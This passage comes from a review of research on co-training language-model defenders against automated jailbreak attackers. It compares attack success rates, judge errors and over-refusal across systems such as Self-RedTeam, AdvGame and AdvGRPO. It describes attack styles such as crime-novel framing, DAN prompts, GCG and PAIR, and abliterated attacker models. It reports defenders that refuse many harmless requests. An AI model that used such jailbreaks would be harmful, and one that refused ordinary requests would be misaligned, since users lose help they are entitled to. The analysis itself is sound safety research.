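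This is hard to reconcile with Eiras and colleagues' results, in which the two best judges were right more than 90 per cent of the time on the original answers. The choice of answers probably explains much of the difference. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues asked people to check only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Suppose a judge correctly labels all of 900 plain refusals but only about half of 100 doubtful answers. It is about 95 per cent accurate overall but no better than chance on the doubtful answers, and when few answers are harmful, the doubtful ones largely determine the ASR. Because people checked only flagged answers, we also can't use Schwinn and colleagues' study to estimate how many harmful answers judges miss overall.

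Judges and annotators may also define harm differently. The annotators counted an answer as harmful if it went along with the request, even if the instructions wouldn't work or came with many caveats. A judge that counts only usable instructions as harmful would disagree with some of those labels, even if it applied its own definition correctly. The study didn't include adversarially trained defenders, so judges' error rates on them could be higher or lower than those it found.

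### Why a second judge may not be enough

The judge's most worrying misses are the ones it shares with the reward model, because the test then can't reveal what the training got wrong. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a language model gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly.

Paulus and colleagues compared two ways of judging answers during training: scoring them one at a time and comparing them in pairs. The version trained with individual scores appeared to do better on validation prompts, but each version was evaluated by its own judge. When GPT-4o judged both, the version trained with individual scores failed on about three times as many HarmBench prompts as the one trained with pairwise comparisons.

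Using a different judge for the final test than for training is a sensible minimum. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this, training with scores from GPT-4.1 and testing with each benchmark's recommended classifier. But different judges can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that on answers all but one of their judges had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy could be as low as 17 per cent. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, it would have stayed near the usual 50 to 60 per cent. A majority vote can't correct errors that most of the judges share, so some of the labels have to come from people.

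Human labels also contain errors. Schwinn and colleagues checked 90 labels from their hired annotators and agreed with 95 per cent. A 5 per cent error rate is tolerable for comparing judges but too high for measuring an attack success rate of 2 per cent, so more than one person should read doubtful answers. Mazeika and colleagues suggest testing the judge beforehand on unusual answers: refusals that then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request.

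False alarms also add up when an attacker can try many times. If a judge flags 3 per cent of safe answers and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe defender has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tries at the same request. So the strongest tests, which allow the most tries, are the most exposed to this error. Schwinn and colleagues studied one attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. Against one model, it had the highest attack success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before concluding that the attack worked.

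Some judges give different verdicts on the same answer, so one run of a test may not be representative. *The Great Pretender* (2026) treats this randomness as a source of error separate from the randomness of the attack, and cites earlier work in which safety scores varied surprisingly between runs.

### Fifteen failures in 320 prompts

Even with a perfect judge, chance affects the results because the test sets are small. Bullwinkel and colleagues report HarmBench attack success rates of 4.7 per cent for a defender trained against a larger attacker and 8.1 per cent for one trained against a smaller attacker. These rates appear to correspond to 15 and 26 failures among 320 prompts.

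The number of prompts needs checking. *MAGIC* (2026), another paper on co-training, describes a plain test set of 320 prompts, while Liu and colleagues put HarmBench's plain set at 321. The two trained defenders' ASRs fit either number, but the untrained model's ASR of 18.8 per cent fits 320 and not 321. Sixty failures in 320 is 18.75 per cent, while no whole number of failures in 321 rounds to 18.8. So 320 is very probably right, although a much larger set, such as the 1,500 attacked prompts, could also produce all three percentages.

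With 320 prompts, the 95 per cent intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, are:

| Failures | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 320 | 4.7% | 2.9% to 7.6% |
| 26 of 320 | 8.1% | 5.6% to 11.6% |

The two results differ by 3.4 points. If we treat them as independent samples, the interval for that difference is about −0.4 to 7.2, and two equally safe defenders would differ by at least this much about one time in 13. Researchers would need roughly 800 prompts per defender to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

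Both defenders answered the same prompts, so the comparison depends on which prompts each one failed as well as how many. If all 15 of one defender's failures were among the other's 26, their results differ on only 11 prompts, and the same defender did better on all 11. Chance would produce such a one-sided result about one time in a thousand. If the two defenders failed on entirely different prompts, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 26 about one time in eight. Finding out which case is closer to the truth would require the results for each prompt, not just the totals.

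These intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. They leave out variation between training runs, and each of the two defenders came from a single run. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their full method with three random seeds, the HarmBench ASR had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The judge's errors add further uncertainty. With the error rates in the earlier example, about nine of the 15 flagged answers would be safe. At a minute each, a person could check all 320 answers in less than six hours.

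Identical scores can mislead too, if they come from different tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues' table also shows 4.7 per cent for AdvGame, but that figure is from Paulus and colleagues, who used attacked prompts and GPT-4o as judge. The same untrained model scored 31.6 per cent in that test and 18.8 per cent in Bullwinkel and colleagues' own.

### What a report should state

- The source of the training prompts, what is new about each test set (wording, topic, attack method or attacker), and how many near-copies the researchers removed.
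- The exact version of each test set, with the number of prompts and failures, the number of answers per prompt, the temperature and the length limit.
- Results on the same prompts for the starting model and for a model with ordinary safety training.
- Refusal rates on harmless prompts that use the same disguises as the harmful ones.
- The reward model, the judge, and the judge's miss and false-alarm rates against human labels on this defender's answers.
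- Intervals, results for each prompt, and the number of separate training runs.
- For an adaptive attacker, how many tries it had and what it could see of the defender.

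## How far have trained defenders improved on prompts they never saw?

Since 2025, several research groups have co-trained a defender with an attacker and then tested the defender on prompts from outside its training data. The easiest results to compare come from three groups that used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Alibaba. In all three, training cut the model's harmful answers to plainly worded requests by roughly 70 to 75 per cent. The cut ranged from about 40 to more than 90 per cent on requests that hide their purpose, and from zero to 72 per cent on a set of older jailbreaks.

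### Three ways to train one model

Self-RedTeam, from the University of Washington and Stanford, appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It trains a single network to play both attacker and defender. Each role reasons before it writes, and neither sees the other's reasoning. Liu and colleagues used it on five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and an "abliterated" copy of that Llama model, whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The WildGuard classifier supplied the labels used for the reward. Training on the attack-and-defense game alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation, so the researchers mixed in 30,000 everyday examples with answers from the starting model.

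AdvGame, from Meta, appeared at the same conference and keeps attacker and defender in separate networks. Paulus and colleagues paired their Qwen defender with a Qwen attacker, and their Llama defender with an abliterated attacker because the ordinary Llama model refuses to write attacks. A larger language model acts as judge, choosing between pairs of answers as described earlier, and its choices train both networks. The attacker rewrites each request in two ways, and the judge decides which rewrite did more damage by comparing the defender's better answer to one with its better answer to the other. This preference optimisation is "online" because the answers come from a running average of the networks' recent versions, not a fixed collection.

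Microsoft's AdvGRPO, from June 2026, also uses two networks but trains them with GRPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker against GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than the one it would later face. They then alternated between training the attacker and the defender, ten steps each, for up to 500 steps. Half of the defender's requests were harmful prompts from AdvBench and half were harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers trained small add-on modules instead of the whole network, so they needed only four graphics processors, compared with 16 for AdvGame.

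### The published comparison

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared all three systems. The first four columns give the ASR in per cent, and the last gives the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the defender answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
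| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

At face value, Self-RedTeam improves safety a lot on WildJailbreak but hardly at all elsewhere, and it makes the model refuse 13 per cent more of the harmless requests. AdvGame looks the safest but refuses almost one in five harmless requests. AdvGRPO seems to match AdvGame on two of the four prompt sets while adding almost no refusals of harmless requests.

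Most of that reading is wrong because the table's rows come from two different evaluations, so the mismatch noted earlier for AdvGame's HarmBench score affects every row. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they took the baseline figures from AdvGame's paper. The Self-RedTeam and AdvGame rows do match that paper, apart from rounding, but the untrained row does not. For the same untrained model, Paulus and colleagues report 69.6 per cent on WildJailbreak, 36.3 on DAN and 38.6 on WildGuardTest, and they found that it answered only 82.4 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests.

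The two groups graded answers differently. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether an answer was harmful, while the standard test suite measures whether the model refused. Their HarmBench and WildGuardTest figures in this table cover only attacked prompts, while Bullwinkel and colleagues' HarmBench figures are almost certainly for plain ones. If so, Self-RedTeam's apparent fall from 18.8 to 16.8 per cent on HarmBench compares plain prompts before training with attacked prompts after it.

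Liu and colleagues also tested the untrained model, which scored 86.4 per cent on WildJailbreak and 39.0 on DAN and answered 94.8 per cent of harmless XSTest requests. All three figures are within a point of Bullwinkel and colleagues' own, which suggests that the remaining set of measurements is the outlier. AdvGRPO's results should therefore be compared with those that Self-RedTeam's developers published, and the copied row should be compared only with AdvGame's results.

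### Each defender against its own starting point

It is fairer to compare each trained defender's results with the same group's results for the untrained model. Self-RedTeam appears twice because two groups tested it.

| Test set | Self-RedTeam, tested by Liu and colleagues | Self-RedTeam, tested by Paulus and colleagues | AdvGame, tested by Paulus and colleagues | AdvGRPO (14B attacker), tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues |
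|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain | 16.3 → 4.4 (−73%) | 11.9 → 3.8 (−68%) | 11.9 → 3.1 (−74%) | 18.8 → 4.7 (−75%) |
| HarmBench, attacked | 27.8 → 16.1 (−42%) | 31.6 → 16.8 (−47%) | 31.6 → 4.7 (−85%) | not reported |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 86.4 → 48.9 (−43%) | 69.6 → 41.1 (−41%) | 69.6 → 8.5 (−88%) | 85.9 → 21.2 (−75%) |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 (−43%) | 36.3 → 36.3 (0%) | 36.3 → 10.3 (−72%) | 39.3 → 24.0 (−39%) |
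| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 (−41%) | 38.6 → 22.0 (−43%) | 38.6 → 1.2 (−97%) | 23.7 → 1.7 (−93%) |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 94.8 → 96.0 | 82.4 → 82.8 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 95.6 → 93.6 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2 → 97.9 | 100.0 → 98.4 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 88.8 |

(The WildGuardTest figures in the first three columns are for attacked prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a single figure without saying which part of the set it covers.)

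The systems perform almost equally on plain requests. Each removes about three-quarters of the failures, and AdvGame and Self-RedTeam differ by two or three requests out of 320 in the same evaluation. They differ more on disguised requests, where Self-RedTeam removes a little over 40 per cent of the failures and AdvGame removes more than 80 per cent.

The two evaluations of Self-RedTeam also agree surprisingly well. They used different judges and their absolute figures differ by up to 17 points, but the relative reductions differ by no more than five points on four of the five harmful test sets. Liu and colleagues trained with WildGuard's labels and also used WildGuard in their evaluation, so the defender could have learned to exploit that classifier's mistakes. But the improvement is nearly the same when judged by GPT-4o, which played no part in the training. Liu and colleagues also trained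 a version with labels from Qwen3Guard, a classifier from another developer, and tested it with WildGuard. It did better than the WildGuard-trained version on eight of the 11 measures, which would be odd if the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes.

AdvGame has no such outside check, and its WildJailbreak result may be slightly inflated. Paulus and colleagues trained on the plain requests in WildJailbreak and, while tuning the method, tracked progress on 512 disguised requests from the same dataset. If they chose their settings by those scores, they were partly fitting the method to WildJailbreak's style of disguise. But the attacked HarmBench prompts come from other attack methods aimed at other models, and AdvGame's reduction on them is almost as large. Most of its gain on disguised requests therefore seems to be real transfer.

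AdvGRPO's three repeat runs, which were shorter than the main one, give an idea of how much its results vary. The average ASR was 21.8 per cent on WildJailbreak (standard deviation 5.4 points) and 22.9 per cent on DAN (standard deviation 5.8 points). AdvGRPO is thus clearly ahead of Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, where Self-RedTeam's ASR is 48.9 per cent. On DAN the two are indistinguishable, although the published table shows AdvGRPO 12 points ahead.

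These test sets cover new requests, new disguises and prompts from other attackers, but not new topics. None of the three groups removed a whole kind of harm from the training data to test whether the defender could still handle it, so the results don't show whether the defenders learned a general sense of what is harmful or became familiar with a broad list of subjects.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

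The Self-RedTeam paper claims in its abstract that safety improves by "up to 95%" across 14 benchmarks. This seems inconsistent with a table in which the same system lowers three of four attack success rates by about 10 per cent or less. The discrepancy is mostly explained by differences in what the two results measure.

The 95 per cent figure is a maximum and appears to describe Llama 3.1-8B on the plain requests in WildGuardTest, where the ASR fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. That model already refused most of those requests, so a drop of six percentage points was a large relative reduction. Qwen2.5-14B had an even larger relative reduction on the same requests, from 2.2 per cent to zero. On disguised prompts, the relative reductions were 44 to 68 per cent for the Llama model and 41 to 43 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

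Of the 14 benchmarks, two count answers to harmless requests and three are attack programs that search for failures. Of the remaining nine, six count failures and three count refusals. Liu and colleagues report average improvements across these nine of 33 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 40 for the middle one, and 45 for both the largest Qwen model and Llama. These averages mix percentage reductions in failures with percentage increases in refusals, and the same change looks much smaller as a rise in refusals. On StrongREJECT, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing 92.0 per cent of harmful requests to refusing 97.9 per cent. The paper records this as an improvement of 6 per cent, but the share of requests the model failed to refuse fell from 8.0 to 2.1 per cent, a reduction of 74 per cent. If all nine measures are expressed as failures, the average improvement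 for this model is about 56 per cent instead of 40.

The headline figure overstates the typical result, while the published average probably understates it. Neither figure contradicts the comparison table, where the small reductions for Self-RedTeam come from mismatched rows, but the results for DAN do conflict.

### The trouble with DAN

Trained defenders have improved least reliably on the DAN jailbreaks. AdvGRPO removed 75 per cent of failures on WildJailbreak but only 39 per cent on DAN, where its defender still failed on 72 of 300 prompts. GPO, the earlier system that rewarded varied attacks, also prevented a smaller share of failures on jailbreak methods missing from its training.

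The two groups' results for Self-RedTeam conflict, possibly because they tested different copies of the model. Liu and colleagues measured a fall in ASR from 39.0 to 22.2 per cent, while Paulus and colleagues found no change in ASR after training. Paulus and colleagues used a Qwen checkpoint supplied by Self-RedTeam's developers, which may be older than the models in the 2026 paper.

The grading could also explain it. Suppose a DAN prompt gets the untrained model to agree to ignore its safety rules without saying anything dangerous. A grader that checks for refusals would count this reply as a failure, while one that checks for harm would not. If training mainly turned such harmless replies into refusals, the ASR would fall on the refusal test but not on the harm test. Nobody has published the individual answers needed to check this, so it is unclear whether Self-RedTeam made Qwen2.5-7B any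 safer against this kind of attack.

AdvGame's unusually large fall, from 36.3 to 10.3 per cent, didn't recur when Paulus and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 3.1-8B. That model's ASR on DAN went from 49.3 to 42.0 per cent, or from 148 failures to 126. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 14. Yet on attacked WildGuardTest prompts, the same Llama defender's ASR fell from 29.7 to 2.1 per cent, so strong results on one family of disguises evidently don't guarantee even moderate results on another.

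Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their defender did poorly on DAN because its attacker had converged on a narrow range of disguises. The next section examines this explanation.

### The cost in harmless requests

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO barely changed how many XSTest prompts the model answered, when each trained model is compared with the untrained model graded by the same group. In Paulus and colleagues' evaluation, the untrained model answered 206 of the 250 prompts, the Self-RedTeam model 207 and the AdvGame model 203. In the other group's evaluation, AdvGRPO's count went from 239 to 234. Differences of this size could easily be chance. The published table shows drops of 13 or 14 points for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame because Paulus and colleagues' grading credits every model with fewer answers than the other group's does.

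The methods differ in how often their trained models refuse WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which are disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' evaluation, the model refused about one in 125 of these before training. After AdvGRPO training with the 14B attacker, it refused about one in nine. AdvGame's defender refused about one in 18, and Self-RedTeam's about one in 50 or 60.

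So the defenders may simply have become warier of all disguised prompts. A rough check is to subtract the ASR on WildJailbreak's harmful requests from the percentage of its harmless requests that the model answers. A model that treats all disguised prompts alike would score around zero, and a perfect one would score 100. (The check is rough because an answer to a harmful request can be neither a refusal nor harmful.) By this measure, all three defenders got much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' evaluation, AdvGRPO raises the untrained Qwen model's score from 13 to 68. In their developers' evaluations, Self-RedTeam goes from 13 to 49 and AdvGame from 30 to 86.

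In AdvGRPO, training against the 14B attacker instead of the 7B one lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak by 10.5 points, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests answered by 6.8 points. The gap between the two rates widened by less than four points, so much of the safety gain on this set comes from refusing more often, whether or not the request is harmful.

On Llama 3.1-8B the cost was far higher. These are Paulus and colleagues' figures, in per cent:

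| Llama 3.1-8B defender | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Gap | DAN ASR | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.6 | 98.8 | 40.2 | 49.3 | 84.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 72.8 | 61.3 | 32.3 | 75.6 |
| AdvGame | 6.4 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 42.0 | 88.0 |
| AdvGame, trained with GRPO | 1.5 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 0.3 | 80.8 |

The defender in the bottom row has by far the lowest attack success rates, with a single failure on DAN's 300 prompts. But it also refuses more than half of the harmless disguised requests. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless disguised requests is only four points wider than the untrained model's, so nearly all of its apparent progress on WildJailbreak is over-refusal. The standard AdvGame defender did learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, though it refuses three in ten of the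 harmless disguised requests. This over-refusal did not show up on XSTest's plainly worded prompts, where the AdvGame defender complied more often than the model it started from.

Liu and colleagues got a much better result for Self-RedTeam on the same Llama model than Paulus and colleagues, who trained their own copy with the published code. Liu and colleagues' version still answered 93.6 per cent of the harmless disguised requests, while its ASR on the harmful ones fell from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent. Its score on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions fell from 24.7 to 21.4, while the copy's fell from 29.9 to 13.1. Liu and colleagues report a similarly large drop in a Qwen model when they left out the everyday examples, so the Llama copy may have been trained without them.

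Self-RedTeam's moderate gains, which came with almost no side effects, seem fairly good compared with the results of two other kinds of safety training. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, which trains a model to stay safe while its internal activations are being disturbed. It eliminated nearly all harmful answers, but the Llama model then answered only 0.4 per cent of harmless XSTest requests, down from 92.4, and the Qwen model 55.2 per cent, down from 94.8. CircuitBreaker, which retrains the internal patterns behind harmful output, preserved the Qwen model's abilities but barely lowered its ASR on attacked WildGuardTest prompts, from 30.3 per cent to 29.7.

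Co-training mostly preserved general ability. With AdvGRPO, scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within a point of the untrained model's. In Paulus and colleagues' evaluation, the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B lost almost ten points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. AdvGame's version lost none on that test but about four points on BBH, a set of harder reasoning problems.

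### Larger models and weaker starting points

All of these defenders are small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Only Self-RedTeam's developers tried their method at several sizes within one model family, and its relative gain grew with size. The figures are the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training, from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
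| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 (−38%) | 51.7 → 33.0 (−36%) | 26.5 → 17.8 (−33%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 (−43%) | 39.0 → 22.2 (−43%) | 27.8 → 16.1 (−42%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 (−50%) | 21.7 → 10.6 (−51%) | 13.1 → 6.4 (−52%) |

The trend is consistent across all three test sets, which is mildly encouraging. But three sizes of one model family are too few to forecast how models many times larger would do, and the largest of the three still gave harmful answers to more than a third of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts.

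The abliterated Llama model shows what the method can do without earlier safety training. Its failure rate on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts fell from 99 per cent to 24 per cent, close to the 21 per cent of the version that started from the ordinary Llama model. On DAN it still failed much more often than that version, at 40 per cent against 24, and it answered fewer harmless disguised requests, at 81 per cent against 94. Co-training can therefore supply most of a model's safety by itself, but the resulting defender is less safe and less helpful than one that had conventional safety training first.

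### MAGIC and TriPlay-RL

In *MAGIC*, also at ICML 2026, a separate attacker rewrites each request over several turns while the defender learns to recognise and refuse it. According to the abstract, the defender generalises to unseen attack patterns without becoming less helpful, but the abstract includes no figures to compare with the other systems' results.

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train the evaluator as well as the attacker and defender, updating each in turn. The evaluator classifies each of the defender's answers as unsafe (−1), a bare refusal (0), or safe and useful guidance (+1), so a defender that always refuses gets no reward. To keep the evaluator accurate as the attacks change, the researchers retrain it on fresh answers, using the majority verdict of several other models as the correct label.

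Tan and colleagues started with only 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, combined each with nine kinds of disguise, and had the attacker develop the resulting 1,800 prompts further. They trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as defenders and tested them on other benchmarks. After ten rounds, the largest defender's attack success rate had fallen from 13.9 to 4.4 per cent on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent on JailBreakBench, reductions of 68 and 85 per cent. These relative gains are similar to those of AdvGRPO and AdvGame, but the base models and test sets differ too much to rank the three methods.

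Scores on programming, science and mathematics hardly changed, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the reward for useful guidance prevented the usual trade-off between safety and ability. Those tests don't measure over-refusal, because nothing in a mathematics problem sounds dangerous. The defender trained only on attacks, not on harmless requests, and the researchers scored WildJailbreak only by its ASR. A model can keep its ability scores and still over-refuse. AdvGame's GRPO version of Llama 3.1-8B, for example, scored within a point of the untrained model on knowledge and science questions but refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests.

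## What makes the improvement carry over widely or narrowly?

The co-trained defenders became much safer against some disguises and barely safer against others. Researchers have attributed this to the variety of the training attacks, the strength of the attacker, the way the defender learns and the number of examples it learns from. The best way to test such an explanation is an ablation, which means retraining the system with one part removed and everything else unchanged. No one has run an ablation for some of these explanations, and the existing ablations used few training runs.

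### Variety in the attacks

An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning tends to repeat itself, while a language model only prompted with a few examples writes varied attacks that mostly fail. To get attacks that are both varied and successful, Beutel and colleagues first generated a long list of goals, each with its own grading question, so that an attack received little reward if it elicited something other than its goal. The resulting attacks covered many subjects but still relied on a few tactics, so the researchers had the attacker write several attempts in a row while seeing its earlier ones, and rewarded it for changing its style.

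Training the defender alongside the attacker also seems to keep the attacker's prompts varied. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam's attacker wrote prompts 17.8 per cent more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a frozen defender. The difference in tactics was larger, with the frozen defender's attacker using a single tactic for 86.3 per cent of its prompts, while no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of Self-RedTeam's. The frozen defender's attacker also kept writing about disinformation campaigns, even when it started from unrelated requests.

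This doesn't show that variety made the defender safer, because the attacker trained against a frozen opponent was never used to train a defender. Another result in the same paper suggests that variety may matter little. Self-RedTeam's attacks were least varied when the model wrote them without reasoning first. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen defender trained without reasoning failed on 3.1 per cent of attacked HarmBench prompts and 30.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 4.6 and 27.2 per cent when trained with reasoning. Removing the reasoning changes the defender as well as the attacker, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety either. But if the attacks on this model were as repetitive as the paper's training curves suggest, the repetition did little harm to its safety.

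Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to stop AdvGRPO's attacker from relying on its crime-novel framing. Both act on token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The first, a bonus for higher entropy, made the prompts slightly more diverse in meaning, from 0.30 to 0.34 on their scale, but cut the attacker's success rate from 84 to 73 per cent. The new prompts mentioned documentaries and training courses as well as novels, so the framing was still much the same. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. The second method rebalances the training signal to keep entropy steady, and it left both diversity and success almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that the reward itself causes the narrowing, because it reinforces whichever framing works.

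AdvGRPO's developers also suggest that their attacker's lack of variety may explain why their defender did poorly on DAN, but they didn't test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker. They measured diversity in attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, so their diversity figures don't describe the prompts that the defender trained on. Comparison with Self-RedTeam gives the explanation little support. Self-RedTeam's attacker used several tactics, yet in its developers' tests the 7-billion-parameter defender had 43 per cent fewer failures on DAN, only slightly better than AdvGRPO's 39 per cent.

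The best evidence that variety helps comes from an ablation in GPO, where adding a diversity reward cut the defender's failures on held-out jailbreak methods by about a third. The ablation used an older system and included no check for over-refusal.

### A stronger attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one defender against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and another against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. Before co-training, the larger attacker was somewhat stronger, succeeding against GPT-4.1 on 79.5 per cent of HarmBench requests, compared with 69.5 per cent for the smaller one. The defender trained against the larger attacker had a lower attack success rate than the other defender, by 10.5 points on WildJailbreak and 1.7 points on DAN.

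The DAN difference is five prompts out of 300. The WildJailbreak difference is larger but could be due to chance, because each defender came from a single run. Given how much the three repeat runs varied, two runs of the same method would differ by 10.5 points or more about one time in six. The stronger attacker's defender also refused more harmless requests (see the previous section).

A second test concerns the attacker's training against GPT-4.1 before it meets the defender. Without this stage, the defender soon wins almost every time, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender's rewards are then nearly equal, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker. An abliterated Llama model succeeded on only 14 per cent of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1.

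The table shows the effect of removing the head start or one of two other parts of the method. Each row gives the average ASR, in per cent, and the standard deviation over three runs of 300 steps.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |
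| Rewards added together before normalisation | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Players alternate every step instead of every ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues infer that the attacker's strength has a significant effect on the defender. The averages are consistent with this, but the runs vary too much to confirm it. If the head start made no difference, three runs of each version would still produce a gap as large as the one on WildJailbreak about two times in five, and as large as the one on DAN about one time in four. A single bad run could account for the WildJailbreak result. Runs of 22, 23 and 51 per cent, for example, would give nearly the same average and standard deviation. At this level of variation, researchers would need more than 20 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference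 of ten points.

All 12 comparisons in the table use the same three runs of the full method, so if those runs were lucky, every other row would look worse. The full method's lead in 11 of the 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. The full method also answered slightly fewer harmless XSTest requests than the other versions, 95.6 per cent against 96.3 to 96.9, although those differences are well within the noise too.

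The head start might improve the reliability of the results more than their average, since the WildJailbreak results varied three times as much without it. That would help a developer who can do only one run. But with three runs per version, chance alone would make the spreads differ this much nearly one time in five.

Strength alone doesn't make an attacker useful for training either, as the GCG attacks in MART showed.

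### Fixed prompts or a live attacker

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, without an attacker. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B as percentages. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates.

| Training | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, attacked | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
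| None | 5.6 | 13.1 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 99.2 |
| Fixed prompts | 0.5 | 8.3 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 98.3 |
| Self-play | 0.5 | 4.6 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
| Fixed prompts and everyday examples | 1.1 | 8.4 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 98.8 |
| Self-play and everyday examples | 1.0 | 6.4 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 96.9 |

The two methods do equally well on plain requests, but self-play does better on most disguised ones. Adding everyday examples, which the model needs to stay good at conversation, shrinks this advantage from 24 points to 13 on WildJailbreak and removes it on DAN.

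Liu and colleagues credit self-play's advantage over the fixed-prompt version to an attacker that keeps adapting, but their appendix suggests a simpler cause. In self-play, the attacker rewrites half of the starting requests to disguise them, and the defender gets the other half unchanged. The fixed-prompt version has no attacker, so it apparently used all the requests unchanged. If so, its defender never trained on disguised requests, which may be why it handled them less well.

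To test whether the attacker's adaptation matters, researchers would need to train a defender on disguised prompts that an attacker wrote once and never updated. The fixed-prompt defender trained on plain requests, which may simply be easy to learn to refuse, and this weakens the paper's claim that it overfitted to static attacks.

### Rewards or imitation

The most careful comparison of learning methods comes from Kim and colleagues, who developed TARS. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters in four ways, using the same prompts and matching the amount of computation:

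- Imitation, in which the model copied eight examples of reasoning and answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1.
- DPO, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse responses, ranked by the rewards used in TARS.
- Reinforcement learning on answers alone, without reasoning.
- TARS, which is reinforcement learning with reasoning before the answer.

They trained each version five times, with harmful prompts making up between 10 and 90 per cent of the total. They then measured safety on HarmBench under four attack methods, and over-refusal on XSTest. The results show how safe each method is at a given level of refusal, which makes the comparison much fairer than a single pair of attack success rates.

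TARS gave the best balance on average. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also beat imitation with reasoning, so copying long explanations from a larger model wasn't enough. Adding more harmful prompts made the models trained by reinforcement learning safer, but they also refused more. It hardly affected the other two. Kim and colleagues report that imitation tended to overfit to prompts like those in training.

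This is evidence that reinforcement learning causes wider transfer, at least in a very small model, but why it does so is less clear. The imitation version could learn only from DeepSeek-R1's answers, while TARS could try its own answers and keep those that scored well. DPO used the same rewards but did worse, which suggests that training on the model's own current answers matters as well as the reward.

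The ranking also depends on the attack. Imitation with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning under GCG, but less safe under PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. TARS was safest under both attacks. The table compares TARS with imitation when half of the training prompts were harmful.

| Attack and measure | TARS | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
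| GCG: responses in which the reasoning came to a proper end | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| GCG: safe responses among those | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| PAIR: responses in which the reasoning came to a proper end | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| PAIR: safe responses among those | 94.5% | 73.0% |

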